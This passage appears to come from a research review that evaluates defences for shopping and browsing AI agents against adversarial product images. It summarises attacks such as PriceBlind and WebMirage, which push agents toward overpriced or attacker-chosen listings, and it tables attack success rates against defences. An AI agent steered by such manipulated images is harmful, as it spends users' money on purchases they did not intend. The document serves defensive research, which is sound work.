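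The second check tested whether accuracy rises with the attacker's budget, using ten pages and budgets of 8, 16, 24 and 128/255. It left out 64/255, the budget of the main test. DC's accuracy rose from 70% at 16/255 to 75% at 24/255, when a larger budget should lower it, though the difference is only half a page. At 128/255 it fell to 30%. The attack can therefore lower accuracy when the budget is large enough, but ten pages are too few to rule out misleading gradients.

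Stronger DC's 80.8% is the most promising result in the table, but neither check covered it. More noise may help against an adaptive attacker, as it did for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, or it may only have made the gradients harder for the attack to use.

However, knowing the exact page helps the attacker. A real seller can't choose the competing products or their order, and a photo that has to work in every position would probably succeed less often.

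### Other tests of image defences for agents

Three other studies tested image defences for shopping or browsing agents, and none included a diffusion purifier. Seip and Hein rejected diffusion purification because it was untested on screenshots and would delay every step the agent takes. AgenticPure tests it on screenshots, and the four-step version weakens the objection about delay, at least on a data-centre graphics processor.

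PriceBlind, the attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), makes an agent told to buy cheaply choose an expensive item by moving the item's image embedding towards those of low-priced goods. WebMirage, from *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), makes agents click the attacker's listing on shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home-service sites. The table shows attack success and the agents' accuracy without an attack, both in percent. None of these attacks was tuned to the defences.

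| Attack and budget | Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceBlind, 8/255 | None | 82 | 96 |
| | JPEG, quality 50 | 72 | 94 |
| | Blur | 68 | 92 |
| | Robust-CLIP, an adversarially trained encoder | 58 | 93 |
| | Verify-then-Act | 12 | 88 |
| WebMirage, 16/255 | None | 91.9 | 100 |
| | JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| | Blur | 82.5 | 100 |
| | Noise up to 8/255 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
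| | Noise up to 16/255 | 45.7 | 58.5 |

(WebMirage's clean accuracy starts at 100% because the study kept only tasks that the agents had completed correctly.)

JPEG did far worse here than against PRAC. PriceBlind randomly resizes and pads the screenshot while optimising, which may favour patterns that also survive other processing. WebMirage had twice PRAC's budget. How well JPEG protects evidently depends heavily on how the attacker made the image, even when the attacker did not plan for JPEG.

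Verify-then-Act checks the important constraint, such as the price, separately before the agent may act, without cleaning the image. For requests with a checkable constraint, this worked much better than any image defence in the study, though it lowered clean accuracy by eight points. It wouldn't help when every product on the page meets the request, as in PRAC's shop, or when the right choice depends on what a photo shows, as in AgenticPure's shop.

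All of these attacks work best when the attacker has the agent's model or a close relative. WebMirage images succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on related versions of the model they were made for, but 5% to 24% of the time on different model families. PRAC images optimised on three open models barely changed the choices of GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. PriceBlind did better against closed models, succeeding 35% to 41% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in a simplified, single-question test. A purifier is therefore most useful for agents built on open models, including fine-tuned copies.

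AgenticPure tests only single decisions, while a real agent takes many steps. The WebMirage results suggest that one wrong choice is often enough to cause harm. On real websites, the attack made one agent, SeeAct, select the attacker's listing in 90.0% of runs, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the purchase or booking. Most of the other failures came from page errors, pop-ups and login screens, and few from the agent reversing its choice.

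The purifier's errors can also add up over a task. If the 3-point drop in accuracy measured on unattacked shop pages applied to each step of a ten-step task, and the errors were independent, the purifier would cause a mistake in about a quarter of unattacked tasks. The real loss is probably smaller because many steps only involve large buttons, but nobody has measured it by running an agent with a purifier through a whole task.
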